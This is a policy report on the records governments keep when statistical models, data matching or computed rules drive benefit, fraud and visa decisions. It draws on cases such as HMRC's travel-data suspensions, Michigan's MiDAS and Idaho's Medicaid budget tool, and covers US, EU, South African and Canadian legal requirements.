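# Accountability records for government decisions based on model inferences

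## How a model's output becomes a government decision

Governments use statistical models, data matching and simple computed rules to help decide whom to investigate, whose benefits to stop and which visa applications to examine more closely. Accountability records are the information an agency and its software save while making such a decision, so that someone can later explain, check, challenge and correct it. The subject involves administrative law and record-keeping as much as computing, and some of its best documented failures involved no machine learning.

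In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment insurance. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that over two years MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people, with no human involvement, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy. Because outsiders could not see how the system worked, it took over a decade of litigation and journalism to reveal the causes of the errors: MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, used incomplete data, and made inaccurate calculations.

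In this report, an *inference* is a conclusion about a person or case that nobody observed directly but that a model, matching program or computed rule produced from data. A *flag* is an inference that singles out a case for action, usually because a score passed a threshold. An *adverse decision* is an official act that takes something from a person or restricts them, such as a denial, a debt or a listing.

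### The chain from data to notice

An inference, a threshold, a flag and an official come between the data and the letter a person receives, and an error can enter at any of these stages without anyone at a later stage noticing. One British case involves all of them. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants who move abroad usually lose the right to it. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants who appeared, based on Home Office travel data, to be outside the country. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examines what went wrong in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

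The data came mainly from passenger details that carriers send to the Home Office before departure, so they record intended travel. Someone who booked a flight and then fell ill looks the same in the data as someone who left. HMRC also used only flight data, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and returned over the Irish land border, had a recorded departure but no recorded return.

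The matching program inferred an absence from a missing return, and HMRC suspected that a claimant absent for 12 weeks or more no longer lived in the UK. Either inference can be wrong on its own. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office looked for absences over the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years. Nobody at HMRC had planned this change, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the rate of matches stayed about the same. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father, Simon Pilbrow, who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of and back into Heathrow. HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit. A search of the previous 12 months would not have covered that trip.

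A trained model's inference is harder to pin down because it depends on what the model learned to predict. Amsterdam's Smart Check model, built to screen welfare applications, learned to predict a label, "investigation worthy", taken from past investigations. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and aggregate results. A high score therefore meant that an application resembled those that caseworkers had found suspicious, not that the applicant had done anything wrong. The city sent every application scoring above 0.56 for investigation. Lighthouse Reports concluded from the 2023 pilot that this threshold was too low, because the model flagged too many people and too many of them wrongly.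 Applicants cannot see the threshold or know that a slightly higher one, such as 0.6, might have spared them an investigation.

Agencies attach consequences to a flag even though it is not formally a decision. In Amsterdam, an investigator could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. HMRC immediately suspended payments when it flagged a case.

Agencies usually point to the official's involvement for reassurance. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that staff made each suspension manually. In the pilot, experienced staff had first looked in the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 13% of the matches they investigated. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. A workshop of operations,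 analysis and policy staff made that decision in May 2025 with no formal risk assessment. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of those with suspended payments. A record that a human made the decision would be accurate for both the pilot and the rollout, so it is of little use in showing how decisions were made in either.

Canada's visa triage raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Officers make all refusals there, but *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of how Canadian institutions account for the system, finds that the government's published impact assessment gives little detail on which features the model uses, how it sorts applications into tiers of complexity, or how that sorting affects the outcome. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an application's tier influences the decision.

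Officials do not necessarily follow a model's output. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in which child-protection workers saw an algorithm's output in real time while deciding what to investigate. Workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions of children for injury fell by 21 percent. An official may add a great deal to a decision or almost nothing, and only a record of what the official looked at will show how much they added.

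By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 38% of the suspended claimants were ineligible. It had confirmed another 59% as eligible or cleared them through the payroll check, and the remaining cases were still open. The 59% figure may be somewhat too high, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents. Even so, thousands of families had lost money they were entitled to.

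The people affected learned of the decision from the notice, which is normally the only part of the process they see. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it had not tested on anyone. According to Gilman, the design of Michigan's notices led people to admit to fraud without realising it.

### What agencies write down, and who reads it

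*System documentation* covers the model and the rules around it, and applies to every case. For HMRC it would include the 12-week rule, the search period and the guidance to staff. A *log* is a series of entries that software writes automatically as events happen, such as the time a match arrived or a payment stopped. A *decision record* covers one decision about one person, and an official creates it when making that decision. It would state what the official examined before suspending the claimant's payments and why that seemed enough.

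*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive recording, which software does automatically, from active recording, in which a person has to enter what software cannot capture, such as an official's reasons. It also separates records about a system, which often describe what should happen, from records produced by its operation, which often show what did happen. For example, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, describes a process in which one employee checks the model's flag, another investigates and a third decides. The entry lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot, investigations mostly increased while the chance of finding a problem barely changed.

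The decision record is the piece most likely to be missing. Brandes (2026), an independent researcher, observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome, but less often the step between them: which rule somebody applied, to what material, and with what limits. Brandes holds that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to do four things: explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes derives from these uses ten questions that a record should answer. The argument rests on these uses and has been tried out mostly on synthetic records, so it is not evidence that agencies with such records make better decisions. However, the four uses do suit the people who read government records.

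The person affected first needs an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. Pilbrow could answer "We have no record of your return flight from Vienna" with a boarding pass, but "Our data suggest that you are not resident" leaves a claimant to prove residence without knowing which fact is in dispute. The notice or the record behind it also has to include where to send a response and what would change the result. Gilman regards hearings as essentially useless to claimants while the system behind the accusation remains closed to scrutiny.

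A court or tribunal needs to know the agency's reasons at the time it acted. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in US administration, describes the traditional administrative record as documenting the information an agency considered, the alternatives it evaluated and the reasons for its choice, so that a court can judge whether the agency acted rationally and lawfully. Reasons that an official writes down months later may be accurate, but the judge cannot tell them apart from a rationalisation.

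Auditors want to re-derive decisions, often thousands at once, but Britain's National Audit Office could not get some of the figures it sought from HMRC. HMRC could not easily extract data on how many claimants had received the longer letter, and it had no figures for the average time it took to restore a payment. Amsterdam was unusually open with its material, but when it re-ran parts of its own analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data.

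The agency is also a reader, and probably the one that most needs to see the limits. An official may open a file two years later, when the people who made it may have left. It should read "departure booked, no return by air found" rather than "left the UK", which is far more than anyone knew. Fraud accusations now persist as data that can affect people's housing and job applications, as Gilman points out, so an overstatement in a file can do harm long after the agency has restored the payment.

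### Why an explanation of the model is not enough

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts, which begins before any individual decision and continues after it. People worried about such decisions tend to ask for an explanation of the model, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh consider insufficient. Such an explanation covers how inputs became an output, but often leaves out what a regulator needs to judge whether the agency complied with the law. Their alternative, *reviewability*, draws on administrative law, which has always had to review human decisions without being able to observe the official's thinking. It involves dividing the process into stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and working out which records from each stage are needed to review both individual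 decisions and the whole process.

HMRC's case bears them out. The model there was a rule that anyone can understand: the travel data show an absence of at least 12 weeks. A claimant could have had a complete and accurate explanation of it and still not have learned why HMRC made so many mistakes. For that, a reviewer has to look at each stage:

- **Commissioning:** HMRC planned on experienced staff, and assessed the effect on eligible claimants as a small administrative burden.
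- **Model building:** the search period grew from one year to five.
- **Decision-making:** temporary staff suspended payments without the payroll check.
- **Investigation:** an internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme.

Amsterdam chose a type of model designed for explainability, with only 15 input variables, but shelved it after the pilot. In Canada, a peer review by the National Research Council praised the visa model, a decision tree, for its transparency, but *Is This Not Enough?* notes that the review mainly evaluated the modelling rather than how officers decide. With the largest current models, people cannot explain even how the model reaches its output, because its reasons, if they exist anywhere, are in patterns of activation that people cannot yet interpret. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* concludes that accountability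 will require a new form of record.

Reviewability makes more work for the reader, though. It is a method for deciding what to keep, and it does not specify the format of the records. A reviewer generally has to collect material from several stages and piece it together. Brandes wants people to be able to understand the decision from one record made when the agency issued it. For a parent whose payment has just stopped, the single record is plainly more useful. However, it would not have revealed the May workshop, so an agency that wants both its claimants and its auditors to find what they need has to keep the single record as well as the material from each stage.

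### What a flag is worth

How far a flag can support a decision depends partly on the share of flagged cases that are correct. Suppose a benefit agency pays 100,000 households, seriously overpaying 2,000 and paying the other 98,000 correctly. Its model flags 5,000 households, of which 1,000 were overpaid and 4,000 were paid correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously overpaid | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
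| Correctly paid | 4,000 | 94,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

One in five flags is correct (1,000 of 5,000). The other 4,000 are *false positives*, flags on households without the property the model is meant to detect, and they fall on 4.1% of the correctly paid households (4,000 of 98,000). The model misses half of the overpaid households (1,000 of 2,000).

The agency could truthfully say that its model wrongly flags only about 4% of correctly paid households. It could also say that the model classifies 95% of all households correctly, although a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. For a household that has received a letter from the agency, the relevant figure is that 80% of flags are wrong. All of these figures come from the same table, so an error rate is close to useless unless the record also states which group it is a percentage of.

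The gap between 4% and 80% arises because overpayment is rare. Suppose the agency had tested the same model on a sample in which half of the households were overpaid. If the model still caught half of the overpaid households and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the rest, about 92% of its flags would be correct. Such a sample is plausible, since more than half of Amsterdam's training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging around 7% of the people they dealt with.

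At the invented agency, one in five flagged households has been overpaid. The rate was higher at HMRC, which confirmed 38% of its suspended claimants as ineligible, and lower in Michigan, where only about 7% of accusations held up. A household flagged by the invented agency is ten times as likely to be overpaid as one picked at random, so the flag is a good reason to investigate. It is not enough for a finding, because four out of five flagged households have been paid correctly and an official cannot identify them from the flag alone. To do that, the official has to find information the model did not have, such as a recent payslip or the household's own account of its income.

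## Working out what the law requires the record to show

Few of the laws that govern benefit decisions list the records an agency has to keep. These laws give a person the right to know why the agency acted and to respond, and they let a court overturn the decision if the agency's reasons do not justify it. An agency therefore has to anticipate the questions a claimant or a judge may ask and save the information it needs to answer them.

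### Notice and a hearing in the United States

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as something close to property and held that New York could not stop them without first offering the recipient a hearing. As Brown, Richardson and colleagues explain in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to present evidence and confront adverse witnesses, before the payments end. Courts have applied the same rule to benefit reductions. Under *Goldberg*, whoever decides after the hearing may rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented there, and must state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind them. The statement can be short,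 but one that says only "the system identified an overpayment" does not indicate any evidence.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a full hearing before every termination. How much procedure a person is due depends on three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce it
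- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Eldridge received disability benefits, and his case depended mostly on medical reports, so the Court allowed the agency to stop paying him before holding a hearing.

The risk of error matters a great deal in automated decisions, and an agency that has never measured its error rate will struggle to argue that the risk is low. At the invented agency, where four in five flags are wrong, checking a payslip before stopping payments would be a cheap safeguard.

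The claimant must be able to use the notice to contest the decision. A federal appeals court requires an agency to give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government AI, adds, citing case law, that the claimant must be able to understand the notice. This matters because many claimants have no lawyer to explain it.

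### The grounds the agency gave at the time

US courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that it could not uphold a Securities and Exchange Commission decision on grounds the commission had not relied on. An agency's lawyers therefore cannot defend its decision with reasons they found afterwards. The agency can still reach the same result again on better reasoning, as the commission later did, and the Court upheld that second decision.

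In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal official had refused a bank charter in a brief letter, and a lower court wanted to hold a new trial on the facts. The Supreme Court told the lower court to review the record that already existed. If the letter explained too little, the court could ask the officials for affidavits or testimony about their reasons at the time. If those reasons did not justify the decision, the case had to go back to the agency.

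*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) shows how strictly the Court applies this rule. In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the United States as children, saying the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary wrote a memorandum with additional policy reasons, which the Court refused to consider. An agency in that position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision and defend it.

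An official who approved a flagged case two years ago can testify about whatever she considered, if she remembers it, but not about why the model gave the case a high score. Nobody can explain the score if the agency has since replaced the model and kept no copy. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend that an agency be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, which requires it to keep the inputs, the version of the system and the parameters of the trained model.

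These three cases concern federal agencies. State law governs the review of most state benefit decisions, and a state hearing officer may be able to take new evidence. But a claimant still needs the original reasons to prepare for such a hearing, because without them there is nothing to respond to.

### When the grounds are in software

Idaho pays for home care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An assessor visits each person and fills in a form of about six pages, and a spreadsheet turns the answers into an annual budget. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes the arithmetic. For one woman, K.C., the spreadsheet started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of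 her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other needs. Anyone with the list of amounts could have checked the result by hand, but Idaho refused to share the spreadsheet.

When budgets fell, people could not find out why. In one notice, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quoted in an earlier ruling, the state wrote that it "calculates your individualized budget using information entered on the Inventory of Individual Needs". That applied to every participant, so it could not explain why a particular person's budget had been cut. The court rejected three versions of the notice. By the third, the state had added a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. The judge objected to combining "observed" and "verified" because an assessor who had relied on someone else's comments could tick the box without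 explaining anything, and the participant would not know what to dispute. His solution was to separate the two and make the assessor write down how she had verified the change. In this report's terms, he was asking for the provenance of each fact that had lowered the budget.

Appeals had a similar gap. Managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the agency had defined the phrase, and managers who refused an increase gave no reasons. The court ordered Idaho to write down the standard and the evidence that would satisfy it. It also required the state to find each participant someone competent to help with an appeal, since nearly 39% had no legal guardian.

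The court then examined the tool itself. Idaho began building it with 3,512 participants' records, but its statistical software could use only 733 of them. State staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15% of participants. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they looked at. Idaho knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never counted how many people received too little. It replied that the average participant did not spend the whole budget, but that did not help the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small. The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and ordered a plan to improve it and test it regularly. An agency's test results, or their absence, can therefore decide a case about one person's budget.

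Arkansas lost over a different document, the rule it had proposed to the public. The state had let nurses decide how many hours of home care a person needed, then gave the task to an algorithm. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition had not changed. According to Brown and colleagues, the proposed rule had not mentioned the change of method, and in 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the tool. The state tried an emergency rule, which a court also blocked, and five months later started again with an amended tool and the ordinary procedure. So winning on this ground may only delay a bad formula. Still, an agency needs to be able to show when and how it told the public that software would make a decision nurses used to make.

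In a separate Arkansas case, a federal judge ruled that the state's notice had to refer to the algorithm and to the particular items on a person's assessment that had led to the cut, but did not have to explain in full how the algorithm worked. The Idaho court did not require the notice to mention the budget tool at all. Landau and colleagues would go further than both courts and have agencies tell people whenever an automated process decided their case in whole or in part. That seems the better rule, because a claimant who does not know about the tool will not think to ask whether it works.

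The Houston school district used scores from a private company to decide which teachers to dismiss. The company calculated the scores from pupils' test results using secret methods, so teachers could not check them. In 2017, the federal court hearing the teachers' case relied on an older decision about drug tests, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. In that case, the government had dismissed air traffic controllers who could not have their samples retested because a laboratory had destroyed them. An employee whose score nobody can recalculate is in much the same position. The Houston district had also told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean re-running the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores. The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, and the district settled.

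### Reasons and explanations in the European Union

EU law requires EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law, to give reasons for their decisions. In *Heylens* (1987), after French authorities had refused without reasons to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma, the Court of Justice explained that people must be able to decide, knowing the relevant facts, whether it is worth going to court. Reasons given only after the case has begun come too late for that. Where a benefit depends purely on national law, the duty to give reasons normally comes from national law too.

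Data protection law adds a duty specific to automation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Organisations used to avoid these rules by pointing to the employee who made the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to tell her.

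The same reasoning should apply to a public agency that buys risk scores from a vendor. A court would want to know how heavily officials rely on the scores in practice, even if an official had signed the decision.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result. An agency can work that out only if it has kept the person's input data and the version of the model that processed it.

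Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it applies even when an official really makes the decision. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for public benefits. It probably does not cover a simple rule that people wrote themselves, like HMRC's 12-week test, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such rules.

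It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the main duties for these high-risk systems, including those on logging, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the section containing Article 86, so on a literal reading people have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. However, it did postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so an agency could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. An agency that waits for a court to settle this before keeping records will have none from which to explain the decisions it makes in the meantime.

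### South Africa's automated vetting

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with almost no income. The state checks applicants automatically against government databases and their bank accounts, and refuses those who received more than R624 in a month. Under rules introduced in April 2022, the bank check overrode the databases when they disagreed. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April, partly because the same rules also lowered the income limit and allowed only online applications.

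The bank check could show how much money an applicant had received but not why. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) notes that a deposit might be a loan, or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The National Treasury defended the check as the most reliable proof of a person's means. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (High Court of South Africa, January 2025), Judge Leonard Twala held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, and that "financial support" means regular support to which the person has a right. On that reading, a record that an applicant received R700 in March does not show that the applicant was over the limit. The agency would also need to know where the money came from and whether it came regularly, which its software had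 never recorded.

Applicants could not supply the missing facts later, because the rules limited appeals to evidence included in the application. The government conceded in court that this limit was too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal, though both figures come from the claimants. Whatever the true rates are, an appeal body's agreement with the software is not evidence that the software was right if the body considers only the information the software used.

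The government also complained that the claimants had chosen a form of proceeding that did not require an official record of its reasons for the rules. Twala was not persuaded, because the government had filed several rounds of affidavits and could have given its reasons in any of them. He relied on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government defending a social policy must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice.

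Twala declared the rules that authorised the bank and database checks invalid, along with other rules. allAfrica reported in March 2025 that he had given the government leave to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges at the hearing questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. Judges' questions are a poor guide to their rulings, so the High Court's reading of "income" may still be overturned.

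### Trade secrets

Vendors often refuse on trade secret grounds to disclose how their software works, and Gilman adds that states may not understand the systems they have bought. Courts have handled the trade secret objection differently depending on who needs to see the material.

In Idaho, the assessor copied scores by hand from a copyrighted booklet onto worksheets, where a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but could not copy them or use them at a hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers score best. The court weighed these concerns against the risk of error, using the *Mathews* factors, and ruled that participants could see the pages they needed and show them to the hearing officer, under a protective order limiting further circulation. The U.S.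 District Court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) opened the state's own formula and data to inspection, with redactions allowed only to protect people's identities or a lawful privilege.

Idaho later considered another tool, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing its manual, and the state asked the court to approve the ban. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Judge rules against Idaho Medicaid program* (2023), the judge replied that keeping the manual from them throughout an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process".

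The Houston court was willing to let the company keep its methods secret from the teachers, but if the district could not give them a way to check their scores, the remedy was to stop using the scores to dismiss people. In Arkansas, the state gave the algorithm to the claimants' lawyers during the lawsuit, and the federal judge considered that sufficient. It probably was for those claimants, but someone appealing without a lawyer would not have received the algorithm.

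In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot have a general rule that trade secrets always prevail. Having an authority or court review the material protects vendors better than the Idaho approach does, but it requires a reviewer with enough time and expertise.

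None of these courts let an agency keep using a secret method when the person affected had no information to respond to. An agency that signs a confidentiality clause therefore puts its own decisions at risk. Before it buys the software, it should obtain the right to disclose what a claimant or a court may need. Governments have much more success when they justify secrecy on security grounds.

### Two notices for one household

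Suppose the invented agency's model flags a family of three that receives housing benefit, and the agency decides that they no longer qualify. It could send this:

> Our automated eligibility review has determined that your household no longer meets the requirements of Regulation 14. Your housing benefit will end on 31 May. If you disagree, you may appeal within 30 days.

The family cannot tell whether the problem is their income, their rent or the number of people in their home. They may send in every document they have and still not include the one that is needed. The notice also presents the flag as a finding.

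A better notice is longer, but easier to answer:

> You will not qualify for housing benefit after 31 May, because your income appears to be above the limit of €2,200 a month for a household of three (Regulation 14(2)). You told us in January that you earn €1,900 a month, but your employer, Halden Foods, reported to the tax office that it paid you €2,350 in each of February, March and April. We have not seen your payslips and do not know whether these payments include back pay or expenses, which we do not count as income. A computer model selected your case for checking. A benefits officer then compared your application with your employer's reports on 4 May, and relied on those figures and not on the model's score. If your payslips show that your countable income was €2,200 a month or less, we will continue your benefit. You can send them to the address below, or call us if you need help.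 You can also ask for a hearing and bring new evidence. If you ask for a hearing by 31 May, we will keep paying you until the hearing officer decides. We will send you free copies of everything we relied on.

The family can now check three figures against three payslips. If Halden Foods was repaying travel expenses, the family knows that this matters and how to prove it. The agency has also admitted what it does not know. Its lawyers may see that as a risk, but the admission is the most useful sentence in the letter for the family. The notice also makes it possible to ask whether the officer should have requested the payslips before deciding, which is a fair question.

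The agency can write such a letter truthfully, and defend it, only if it has recorded the facts listed in the table. If the officer simply accepted the flag, including the sentence about her is worse than leaving it out.

| Legal question | Item to record |
|---|---|
| Why did the agency decide this? | The official's reasons, with the date on which she wrote them |
| What standard did it apply? | The text of the rule then in force, with definitions of terms such as "income" |
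| Which facts did it rely on? | Each fact, its source, the period it covers and how anyone verified it |
| How much did the model influence the result? | The output the official saw, and what else she examined |
| Can someone check the calculation? | The inputs and the version of the model or formula |
| How likely was an error? | Dated test results, and the number of decisions reversed on review |
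| Could the person answer in time? | A copy of the notice, the date of sending and any reply |
| Did the agency adopt the method lawfully? | The published proposal, the alternatives considered and the final rule |
| What did the agency withhold? | The material, who claimed secrecy, and which judge or authority saw it |

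## Assessing the system before it is used

An agency can create some of these records only before it starts using a system. Two years later, a reviewer would struggle to establish what error rate officials expected, or what they thought would happen to people the system flagged by mistake. An *impact assessment* is a written evaluation of a system's likely effects on people, which an agency prepares before using the system and updates afterwards. HMRC predicted that its crackdown would put only a small administrative burden on eligible claimants. The prediction was badly wrong, but because it was in writing, a reviewer can compare it with what happened.

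### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A Canadian version of HMRC's 12-week rule would therefore need an assessment.

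The assessment is an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance dated May 2026, instructs departments to fill it in at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, to check that the answers describe the system they built. Departments publish the second version. They must then review their answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

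Sixty-five of the questions measure risk. The last column below gives the points a department might score for a hypothetical model that screens housing benefit claims.

| Area | Subjects of the questions | Questions | Maximum points | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, legal authority, disadvantaged clients | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
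| Algorithm | How explainable it is, whether it keeps learning during use | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and finances, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 88 |

Staff who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing makes a system look safer. This matters most for the data questions, which carry about a third of the points, because a department that bought its model may know little about the data behind it. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be better, since the department would then have a reason to find the answers.

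The other 41 questions concern mitigation and are worth up to 77 points. Ten points are for consultation and 67 for measures such as checking data quality, keeping an audit trail and protecting privacy. The department then works out its level as follows:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the *raw impact score*. The invented model has 88 of 169, or 52%.
2. It adds up the mitigation points. Suppose the department has 62 of 77, or 80.5%.
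3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Here 88 becomes 74.8, which is 44% of 169. With a lower mitigation score, it deducts nothing.
4. It looks up the level for the resulting percentage.

Each level brings its own duties. Those below come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
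|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | System may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | System may decide alone | Written documentation | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human must decide | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human must decide | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

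Other duties increase with the level. At Level I, a department does not have to tell people that it uses the system and can publish one general explanation of common results. At Level IV, it must consult at least two qualified experts, publish a description of the system and explain each refusal to the person concerned.

### Whether mitigation should lower the level

The deduction moves the invented model from Level III to Level II. The department may now use the model to refuse housing benefit with no human involved and without senior approval. With one mitigation point fewer (61 of 77, or 79.2%), the model would have stayed at Level III. Any model with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can drop to Level II in this way.

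A reasonable argument for the deduction is that it encourages departments to plan safeguards early, and that a system with well-tested data and a working appeal route probably harms fewer people. But a department's audit trail does not make wrongly losing a housing benefit any less harmful to a family. A department can also earn mitigation points for measures unrelated to the risks that raised the system's score. It could consult nobody and still qualify by earning all 67 of the other points. It can earn credit for its recourse process, although the directive requires one for every system.

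It would be better to set the duties by the raw score and make the mitigation measures conditions for launch. Under the current rules, a department can move to a lower level by planning safeguards, then fail to put them in place. The second assessment should catch this, but after launch the level changes only if someone completes a new assessment. The published assessment should therefore show both the raw and the reduced score, so that readers can see which duties the deduction removed.

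The department also evaluates its own answers. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) notes that similar tools from Dubai and Ghana rely on self-assessment. Canada's main check is peer review. The questions in the Government of Canada's draft form for reviewers, *Complete the review checklist*, include whether the documentation supports the answers and whether the system belongs at a different level. But under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only systems at Levels II to IV need a review, so a department that wrongly puts its system at Level I avoids the review that might have caught the error.

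The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment insurance work show a raw score of 30, which put the model at Level I under an older version of the questionnaire. The department therefore did not have to get a peer review or notify claimants. That may be fine, since officers recalculate a file when the claimant asks about it, but claimants have less reason to ask if they do not know that a model has affected the order in which officers work.

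### The American threshold

US federal agencies apply a single threshold instead of calculating a score. It is set by *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. AI is *high-impact* if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must presume that some uses meet this test, including detecting fraud against government services and deciding whether someone keeps a benefit.

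For each high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment, if necessary by querying a vendor's product from outside
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the staff who act on the outputs
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

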